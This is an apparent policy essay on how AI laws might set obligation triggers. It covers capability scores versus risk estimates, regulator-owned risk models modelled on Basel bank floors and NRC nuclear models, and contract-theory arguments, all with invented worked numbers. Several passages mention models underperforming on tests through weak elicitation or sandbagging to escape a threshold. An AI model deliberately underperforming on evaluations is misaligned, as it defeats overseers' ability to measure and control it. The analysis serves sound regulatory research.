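Bank regulators let large banks keep their own risk models but limited how much a bank could gain from a low estimate. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders take the first losses. It needs more capital for riskier loans. If a bank gives a $100 million loan a risk weight of 50%, the loan counts as $50 million of "risk-weighted assets", and the bank needs 8% of that, or $4 million, in capital. A bank whose model produces a weight of 25% needs only $2 million for the same loan.

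The Basel Committee's *RCAP Thematic assessments* try to separate differences that reflect real risk from those that reflect banks' practices. For lending, the committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, asked 32 large banking groups to assess the same borrowers, much as the Ispra researchers had asked engineers to assess the same plant. The results, published in 2013, showed that for some banks the choice of method alone could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. The committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets for market risk in the trading book* describes a similar exercise with hypothetical trading portfolios.

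In 2017 the committee agreed an output floor. Each bank has to recalculate its total risk-weighted assets with standardised formulas, and the total it uses can't be lower than 72.5% of the result. Suppose the formulas give $100 billion for each of three banks with identical portfolios, while the banks' own models give $40 billion, $65 billion and $90 billion. The first two banks must use $72.5 billion, and the third keeps its $90 billion. The highest figure was more than twice the lowest before the floor and is about 1.24 times the lowest after it. But if the portfolio really is as safe as the first bank believes, all three now hold too much capital.

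Nobody can yet say how well this has worked. The European Union is raising its floor in steps, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* describes implementation across the EU, Britain and the United States as fragmented. The Basel Committee wants the reforms fully in force before it assesses whether banks' figures have become more consistent.

### Turning a risk limit into a score

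An AI regulator could apply the Dutch approach to the invented estimate of deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks, which multiplied four factors. Suppose it announces that every developer must assume 10 attempts a year, a 0.5 share of attempts that use the model, and 1,000 deaths per success. It also sets a limit of 50 expected deaths a year. The largest permitted rise in an attempt's chance of success is then

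50 / (10 × 0.5 × 1,000) = 0.01,

or 1 percentage point.

No test of a model measures that rise directly, so the regulator has to publish a conversion as well. It might assume that the rise equals 0.05 times the model's score on a named biology test. A model that solved every task would then raise the chance of success by 5 points, and a model would reach the limit at a score of

0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20,

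or 20%.

With every other input fixed, the risk threshold has become a capability threshold, because "at most 50 expected deaths a year" and "at most 20% on this test" now describe exactly the same models. Developers can tell from a model's test score whether it is within the limit, without forecasting anything.

The risk model still matters, because it gives a reason for the 20%. Anyone who objects to that number has to name the assumption they would change, and can work out what difference it would make:

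| Change to the regulator's model | Permitted rise | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 point | 20% |
| 2,000 deaths per success | 0.5 points | 10% |
| 5 attempts a year | 2 points | 40% |
| Share of attempts that use the model is 0.25 | 2 points | 40% |
| Limit of 100 expected deaths | 2 points | 40% |
| Rise equals 0.1 times the score | 1 point | 10% |

The regulator could use the fourth row to set different triggers for different products. It might assume a share of 0.5 for models that anyone can download and 0.25 for those that run only on the developer's computers behind filters. The triggers would then be 20% and 40%, with the ratio based on a stated belief about attackers.

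Under this design, an auditor has to check only the score and whether the developer has put its model in the right category. The argument about attackers, casualties and uplift takes place once, in public, when the agency proposes its numbers and invites comments. METR needed a confidential report and Anthropic's permission to dispute the company's account of its risks. A university biologist or a rival laboratory could dispute the figure of 1,000 deaths without either. The forecast is no easier to verify, but there is only one, and the agency has to give its reasons for it.

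Murray and colleagues come close to proposing such a system in their methodology for SaferAI. They object that companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of risk, and offer six steps for building a model that converts test results into risk estimates. Officials or developers could then compare the estimates with a limit, which they expect quantification to help decision makers set and enforce. Their earlier pilot with the Cybench hacking test was partly meant for regulators, and they concluded from it that benchmarks should match the steps in risk models more closely. Koessler and colleagues use the same arithmetic to derive capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk. A regulator-owned model would add legal force and a single set of inputs for everyone.

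### When everyone shares the same error

If the true number of attempts is 100 a year instead of 10, a model that scores 19% causes 475 expected deaths, not 47.5. The regulator would wrongly exempt every developer below the trigger. When companies make their own estimates, some will probably be too cautious by chance, but a compulsory risk model removes that variety.

The assumptions could easily be that wrong. On a test of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 points, which moves the estimate only between about 40 and 60 deaths. But if each of the regulator's four inputs could independently be off by a factor of three, the combined uncertainty is again a factor of nine. The right trigger could then be as low as about 2%, or too high for any model to reach. The regulator should publish that range along with the 20% so that readers can see how uncertain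 the cut-off is.

One safeguard is for the regulator to copy the NRC and keep a second set of estimates. Developers could continue to publish their own, and the regulator would investigate any large gap between the two. The comparison would work only if the two sides had different sources. AI companies and governments consult many of the same specialists, so the success criteria problem could easily recur.

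Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Intelligence agencies probably have the best evidence about attempted biological attacks, but if the regulator chose 10 based on classified reports, outsiders could check the multiplication but not the 10. The NRC has a milder version of this problem with equipment failures. Coyne explains that it removes proprietary details from the data it receives and publishes averages for the whole industry. An average over dozens of reactors protects each plant's details, but a figure based on three foiled plots might reveal something about each plot. Even the NRC is less open about deliberate attacks, and withholds its procedures for rating failings in cybersecurity and in exercises where mock attackers test a plant's guards. An AI regulator could show the classified evidence to outside experts with security clearance and publish their verdict, but the public would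 still have to trust those experts.

### The conversion from score to uplift

The number 0.05 is the least supported part of the design. The conversion also assumes that each extra task solved helps an attacker equally. Suppose instead that early progress helps little and later progress helps a lot, so that the rise equals 0.05 times the square of the score. A perfect score still means a rise of 5 points, but the trigger moves from 20% to about 45%.

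Existing evidence isn't enough to determine which curve is right. The experts in the Cybench pilot disagreed widely about how much a model with the same test result would help criminals, and the largest laboratory trial with novices found no clear uplift on its core tasks.

A regulator could pay for new trials, but the effect is hardest to measure at the trigger. At a score of 20%, the straight line predicts a rise of 1 percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, a trial would need about 8,100 people in each group. If they worked as many hours as the participants in the existing trial, at the same assumed $25 an hour, their pay alone would exceed $60 million. Testing a model that scores 80% would be far cheaper, because the straight line predicts a rise of 4 points, which a trial could detect with about 640 people per group. But the squared version predicts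 a rise of 3.2 points, which is too close to 4 for the trial to show which version is right, so the regulator would still have to guess the effect at 20%.

Nuclear regulators could check their shortcuts against past events. When the NRC introduced the screening questions that inspectors ask before anyone runs a risk model, it applied them to the most serious events at American plants in 1996. According to the NRC, inspectors using the questions would have sent every one of those events on for closer analysis. An AI regulator has no comparable list of AI-assisted attacks for testing how it converts scores into risk estimates.

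### Keeping the model current

The NRC aims to make major updates to 10 to 12 of its models a year. Its *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* reports that it completed six in fiscal year 2015 because it lacked resources. In 2024 Coyne again gave the rate as six, with plans to reach twelve. At six a year, updating all 67 models takes about 11 years. The agency also makes smaller changes when a particular case requires them, and it made about 30 in 2015. Reactors change slowly enough for this to work reasonably well.

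NRC inspectors once used a set of tables to look up the approximate risk of a fault, which is the nearest nuclear parallel to a published conversion from scores to risk. The tables became less accurate as plants changed their equipment, and the agency eventually replaced them with SPAR instead of revising them all. A table that converts biology scores into uplift would also go out of date as developers released models with new tools or better ways of guiding a novice, even if the scores stayed the same.

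Saturation causes a different error. Under the invented conversion, a perfect score means a rise of 5 points, so the calculated risk can never exceed 250 deaths a year, however capable models become. A second limit at 500 deaths, meant for much more dangerous models, would never apply. The regulator would have to replace the test before models mastered it and estimate a conversion for the new test.

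Frequent updates also have a drawback. If new evidence doubled the expected deaths per success, the trigger would fall from 20% to 10%, and every model that scored between those figures would immediately face new obligations. RIVM's study of 149 situations suggests a way to prepare. Before adopting a revision, the regulator could recalculate the risk for every model on the market, publish a list of those that would cross the limit, and give their developers a deadline to comply.

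### Who would try to influence the numbers, and who would check them?

Once the regulator has fixed everything else, the score is the only number a developer can change. A model that scores 24% would fall below the trigger if it failed just five more tasks in 100. Weak elicitation could easily cause that, so a regulator or auditor would have to run the test.

Developers would also try to influence the assumptions. The attempts, the share and the deaths affect the trigger only through their product, which is 5,000 in this example. A company that wants the trigger at 40% can argue for half as many attempts, half the share or half the deaths, and will choose whichever has the weakest evidence. Officials could also decide on a trigger first and then choose assumptions that produce it. To make this harder, a law could require the agency to publish its assumptions, with reasons, before it sets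 the limit on expected deaths.

A version of the banks' output floor would let a developer use its own risk model but restrict how far it could lower the risk estimate. Suppose the regulator accepts no estimate below 72.5% of the standard calculation. For an AI model that scores 30%, the standard calculation gives 75 expected deaths. The developer may believe that its safeguards reduce this to 20, but the floor is about 54, so the AI model stays above the limit of 50. At a score of 25%, the floor is about 45, so a low estimate from the developer could bring the AI model under the limit. The developer's estimate would make a difference only for scores between 20% and about 28%, so the regulator would have to examine private risk models only in that range. The floor would not correct an error in the standard calculation, and it would give developers no reason to report a risk higher than the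 regulator's.

Maintaining such a model need not be expensive. The NRC estimated that SPAR costs $5.4 million a year, or roughly $70,000 for each of the 75 models it had in 2015, which is less than a quarter of the cost of a first-level AI audit. Finding enough skilled people is harder. The NRC has its own risk analysts and a long-standing contract with Idaho National Laboratory, which updates the models, and it still falls behind. Its inspectors also have to find a fault, such as a broken pump, before anyone can calculate how serious it is, and their time is under pressure. In February 2026, the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reported a staff proposal to cut direct inspection hours by 38%, and the NRC (2026) announced in March that it had approved a leaner oversight process.

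An AI regulator would need people who can run and interpret the tests and people who can maintain the risk model. The British and American institutes have staff who can run and interpret hacking tests, but no government has decades of experience maintaining a risk model for AI. New York's new office will receive income from developers, but legislators would have to amend the state's law before the office could impose its own risk model.

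## Should verifiability decide which quantity triggers obligations?

With a regulator-owned risk model, the capability score is the main number that officials have to check for each new AI model. One could go further and drop risk estimates from the trigger altogether, because nobody can check them. The argument runs as follows:

1. The people who enforce a trigger must be able to check whether a model has met it.
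2. They can check capability scores.
3. They can't check catastrophe risk estimates.
4. Therefore, a capability score should be the trigger.

The industry's position is similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends capability thresholds as a compromise, partly because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. The Forum accepts that these thresholds may miss how people use a system after its release.

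The argument from verifiability rules out risk estimates, but it doesn't establish that capability scores should trigger obligations, because it would support any quantity that officials can check. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) describes training compute as quantifiable and externally verifiable, but a poor guide to danger. Cohere, which develops AI models itself, notes that Falcon 180B performed worse than Llama-3 8B, a model less than a twentieth of its size. If ease of checking decided the matter, officials would use compute instead of capability scores. A defender of scores must therefore also show that they track danger well enough, which verifiability doesn't establish.

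### Does a trigger have to be checkable?

Experts strongly support thresholds that outsiders can verify. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025), a study by researchers from the OECD, Oxford and GovAI, asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that thresholds should be "verifiable by external actors" had the highest average, at 1.56.

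However, the questionnaire defined "verifiable" as a duty to give outsiders the information they need to check whether a model has exceeded a threshold. Someone can support that duty without wanting to abandon quantities that are hard to check, and most respondents apparently did. They agreed that there should be capability thresholds (1.13) and risk thresholds (1.07), but were close to neutral about compute thresholds (0.28), which are the easiest to verify. They were about as worried about the limits of capability evaluations (1.21) as about the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk (1.23).

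Private-sector respondents were close to neutral on average about whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (−0.083), while the others tended to agree (0.697). Companies may distrust risk estimates, or they may prefer to choose their own capability thresholds without having to justify them by a public limit on risk. The survey can't separate these explanations. The averages are consistent with 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others, or multiples of those numbers, so the comparison may rest on few people.

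Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's own network, and only 116 finished the questionnaire. They did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea. Some respondents may have understood "risk threshold" and "capability threshold" differently, since companies use the terms loosely. The survey dates from September and October 2024, before the current American state laws and the EU's code of practice.

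One objection to the first premise is that courts routinely enforce duties they can't measure, such as the duty to drive reasonably. A court could likewise ask whether the developer used a sound method to estimate risk.

That works only if there is an accepted method to compare with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what counts as the state of the art, although the EU's code asks developers to use "state of the art" methods. For now, a developer could try several defensible methods and publish the lowest result. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Enforcers need some way to show that an answer is bad, even if they can't measure the quantity exactly.

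### Seeing something and proving it

The other two premises divide quantities too neatly into those that officials can check and those they can't. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements, distinguishes what the parties can observe from what a court can verify. The main example in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) is a power plant that buys coal from a neighbouring mine. Both sides may know what the coal costs to produce, but if neither can prove it to a judge, the cost is observable but not verifiable, and a contract that ties the coal's price to that cost is hard to enforce.

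A high score on a public test of a downloadable model is verifiable, because a court can appoint an expert to repeat the test. Weak elicitation, which can produce a low score, is often observable but not verifiable. An evaluator who works in the developer's offices may see that the testers hardly tried, but experts might disagree in court about whether their effort was normal. The second premise therefore holds better for high scores than for the low ones that would exempt a developer.

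Nobody, including the developer, can observe the true risk of a catastrophe. But outsiders can examine the argument for an estimate, as METR did with Anthropic's, and may be able to show that a safeguard doesn't work or that an input is wrong. This refutes the strongest version of the third premise, but a court still couldn't use it to determine whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

Economists have designed ways to make an observable fact provable. Hart describes one by Maskin and Tirole. In an example with made-up numbers, the mine's manager might announce a cost of $100 a tonne. If the power plant thinks the cost is $60, it can challenge the figure, and the manager then pays a large fine to a third party and is offered $80 a tonne. A manager whose true cost is $60 would profit by accepting, which would expose the lie, and the plant would collect the fine. If the true cost is $100,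 the manager would refuse and the plant would pay a fine for a false challenge. Since both sides can foresee this, the manager tells the truth from the start.

A regulator could try something similar with a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. A developer that believes its estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance a year should expect liability to cost it an average of $10 million a year. One that privately believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 should expect $100 million. If the regulator offered $55 million a year to any developer that accepted full liability, only the first should accept. But if both would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, the second developer's expected cost would be only $5 million a year, so it would accept too. Even if the mechanism worked, it would reveal only what developers believe. Hart knows of no real contract that uses the original version.

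Hart argues that when a contract can't cover everything, it matters who has the right to decide what happens in the cases it doesn't cover. American contracts with private prisons cover food, hygiene and health care in detail, but include too little about the use of force and the quality of guards, so the contractor can save money by hiring unqualified guards. Similarly, if a law's trigger depends only on a hacking score, the developer decides how carefully to monitor its users. The law could instead let an agency demand safeguards for reasons other than the score. But the developer might then put less effort into inventing its own safeguards, much as Hart expects a mine manager to have fewer ideas when someone else can veto them.

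### What happens to the work nobody measures

A trigger that uses only a score can also do harm when the score is accurate. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their time between several tasks. The paper opens with the example of teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test results. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

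The same thing could happen to a developer's safety team. Suppose the team willingly works 40 hours a week. It spends 20 hours removing dangerous skills from the model, which lowers its hacking score, and 20 hours looking for criminals among the model's users, which no test measures. If each task is useless without the other, one can represent their combined protection as the product of the hours, 20 × 20 = 400.

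Now suppose a law exempts models with low scores from expensive duties, so the company pays the team a bonus for each hour spent on lowering the score. The team works 50 hours, all on the score, and protection falls to 50 × 0 = 0. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, even a small bonus has this effect if an hour on either task is equally tiring, because an hour on the measured task always pays more. They prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of the kind they study is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind an uncertain income.

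Unlike the problem Goodhart's law describes, this one can arise even when the measure remains valid. The model in the example really is worse at hacking, but nobody is monitoring its users.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for time. If removing dangerous skills also taught the team how to recognise criminals, rewarding the first could encourage the second. Employers can also split the tasks between workers, with strong rewards for the one who does the measurable work and a fixed wage for the other. Or they can restrict competing activities, for example by forbidding staff to do private business in office hours. Similarly, a regulator could require a separate monitoring team with no stake in the score, or limit how widely a developer may release a model until its monitoring is adequate. It could also weaken the reward by letting a low score reduce scrutiny without ending it.

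### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose using both quantities, with an acceptable level of risk helping to set capability thresholds. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions, because risk thresholds are harder to evaluate reliably, even though they are better founded in principle.

They would let risk estimates inform both steps without determining either. When a company sets a capability threshold, it should also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several independent layers of protection. It might keep a threshold that the risk estimate suggests is too loose if the model has large benefits or the estimate looks unreliable. The company can also use a risk estimate directly when making a decision about a particular model. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company might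 have to run more tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto a release. These direct uses are a backup in case a capability threshold is set at the wrong level or out of date.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and would give risk thresholds a larger role if estimates become more reliable. The surveyed experts were only mildly in favour of using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (0.56). They agreed more strongly that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22). On whether unreliable estimates are a reason to keep risk thresholds out of strict rules, the average was exactly 0.00. (Schuett worked on both the survey and the proposal.)

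The proposal only partly answers the argument from verifiability, because an official who can check that a model scored 52 still can't check that 50 was the right threshold. The advantage, as with a regulator-owned risk model, is that a regulator can settle the choice of threshold once and in public.

### The case for using risk directly

A supporter of direct risk thresholds can argue from the law's purpose, which is to prevent harm. A capability score doesn't measure how many people want to attack, whether they can get the model, or how well their targets defend themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* makes the related criticism that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the surrounding threats.

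Risk estimates also let a company compare different dangers in a common unit. Suppose a company's hacking threshold allows a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and its biology threshold allows 1 in 100,000, for catastrophes of the same size. The company could spend its whole safety budget on biology while the larger danger comes from hacking. It could not find this mismatch by comparing scores on two unrelated tests. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could find it by estimating both risks, without using either estimate to trigger obligations. But they argue that a risk threshold makes the results harder to ignore, and stops a company from seeing the estimate first and then deciding that the risk is acceptable.

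A limit on risk also lasts longer than a list of tests or safeguards. Developers can meet it in whatever way is cheapest, and they have a reason to invent better safeguards. But the regulator must examine each developer's reasoning and may have to make its own estimates. If it can't, companies will tend to report low risk estimates, a worry the surveyed experts shared (1.44).

### The case against relying on either

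Even if every criticism of risk estimates is right, much of it also applies to capability scores. A low score may reflect poor elicitation, and the meaning of a high one depends on a judgement about attackers. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can list and limit the ways a reactor or spacecraft might fail, but that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI in open-ended use. If they are right, better tests won't remove the problem, because testers can't write tasks for dangers they haven't imagined. One participant in the public consultation accompanying the survey wrote of risk thresholds that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

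On this view, a law should require basic safeguards from every large developer, regardless of its models' scores or its risk estimates. These could include protecting models from theft, monitoring for misuse and reporting incidents. Officials would only have to establish a developer's size, and developers would gain nothing from making their models underperform on tests.

The best objection to imposing the same duties on every large developer is that those duties have to be moderate. A law can require all of them to report incidents, but it can hardly require all of them to guard their models like nuclear weapons. If the strictest safeguards are expensive, somebody has to decide which models need them, and that requires some judgement about capability or risk. Uniform duties also miss small developers with dangerous models. They are better as a minimum for everyone than as a replacement for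 triggers.

### One model under four triggers

Suppose a developer releases a free model to 200 million people. The model solves 35 of 100 hacking tasks. Its filters are easy to bypass, and nobody monitors its users. The law could use a capability threshold of 50 tasks, a risk threshold of a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, or a combination of the two.

The developer assumes that 200 groups could use the model for a catastrophic attack, that each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, and that the model raises an attempt's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. An independent team accepts the last figure, but thinks the free release and weak safeguards put the model within reach of 2,000 groups, each with a 5% chance of trying. The two estimates are

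200 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 0.00002 and 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.001,

or 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,000. Suppose the independent team is right.

If the score alone triggers obligations, the model is exempt. An official who suspects sandbagging can repeat the test, but 35 is the correct score, so a retest would give no grounds for imposing obligations. The same law would impose its full duties on a model that scores 70, even if only 50 vetted researchers can use it.

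If the risk estimate alone is the trigger, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, because the court has two estimates and no way to choose between them. The developer wins if the official must prove that the risk is above the limit, but loses if it must itself prove that the risk is below the limit. Putting the burden on the developer gives the right result here, but the developer of a harmless model could lose too.

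Under a third arrangement, the score triggers scrutiny, and the decision then rests on a risk case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The developer has to convince a reviewer, who can ask for logs and try to get past the filters. This reviewer would probably reject the case after an afternoon of testing the filters. But the developer would have to make its case if scrutiny began at 30 tasks, and not if it began at 50.

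A two-stage system can miss a dangerous model at either stage, so its effectiveness depends on the reviewers and their access to evidence. In the earlier example with 20 dangerous and 20 harmless models, a threshold of 50 missed eight of the dangerous ones and a threshold of 30 missed two. If reviewers then rejected the risk cases of only 60% of the other 18, the two stages together would miss about nine dangerous models, more than the threshold of 50 alone. If they rejected 90%, the total would fall to about four.

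Finally, the obligation could apply when either quantity crosses its threshold. Brundage and colleagues mention a similar option for audits, with one threshold for general capability and others for specific risks, where crossing any one would be enough. This rule would catch the invented model if the independent team's estimate counts, but not if only the developer's does. Suppose the independent estimates miss eight of the 20 dangerous models and wrongly flag four of the 20 harmless ones, while a score threshold of 50 misses eight and wrongly flags one. If the errors are independent, the combination misses about three dangerous models and wrongly flags about five harmless ones. In practice the errors would overlap, because weak elicitation lowers both the score and any risk estimate that uses it.

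| Trigger | Who has to prove what | Result for the invented model | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | The official must show a score of at least 50 | Exempt | Misses weak models that are dangerous because of how people use them; burdens capable models under tight control |
| Risk estimate alone | Depends on the law | Exempt if the official bears the burden, caught if the developer does | Misses developers with low estimates, or burdens harmless models whose developers can't prove their case |
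| Score starts scrutiny, risk case decides | The official must show the score; the developer must then justify the risk | Exempt if scrutiny starts at 50, probably caught if it starts at 30 | Misses models below the first threshold; accepts persuasive but wrong arguments |
| Either one | The official must show that one threshold has been crossed | Caught only if an independent estimate counts | Misses fewer dangerous models; burdens more harmless ones |

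The invented model is dangerous mainly because of how the developer released it, and officials can check much of that without a forecast. They can establish how many people use a model, whether anyone can download it, and how long a skilled tester needs to bypass its filters. The surveyed experts agreed (0.94) that some thresholds should use other factors, such as the number of users or the way a developer releases a model. Verifiability is a good reason to begin with facts like these, but it doesn't justify making the capability score the only trigger.

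For example, a law could start scrutiny at a score of 30 tasks for models with more than 10 million users and at 50 for all others. The invented model would then need a risk case, while a model that scored 35 and had a few thousand users would not. A developer might stay under the user limit by dividing its users among subsidiaries, so the law would have to add up users across them, as California already does with revenue.
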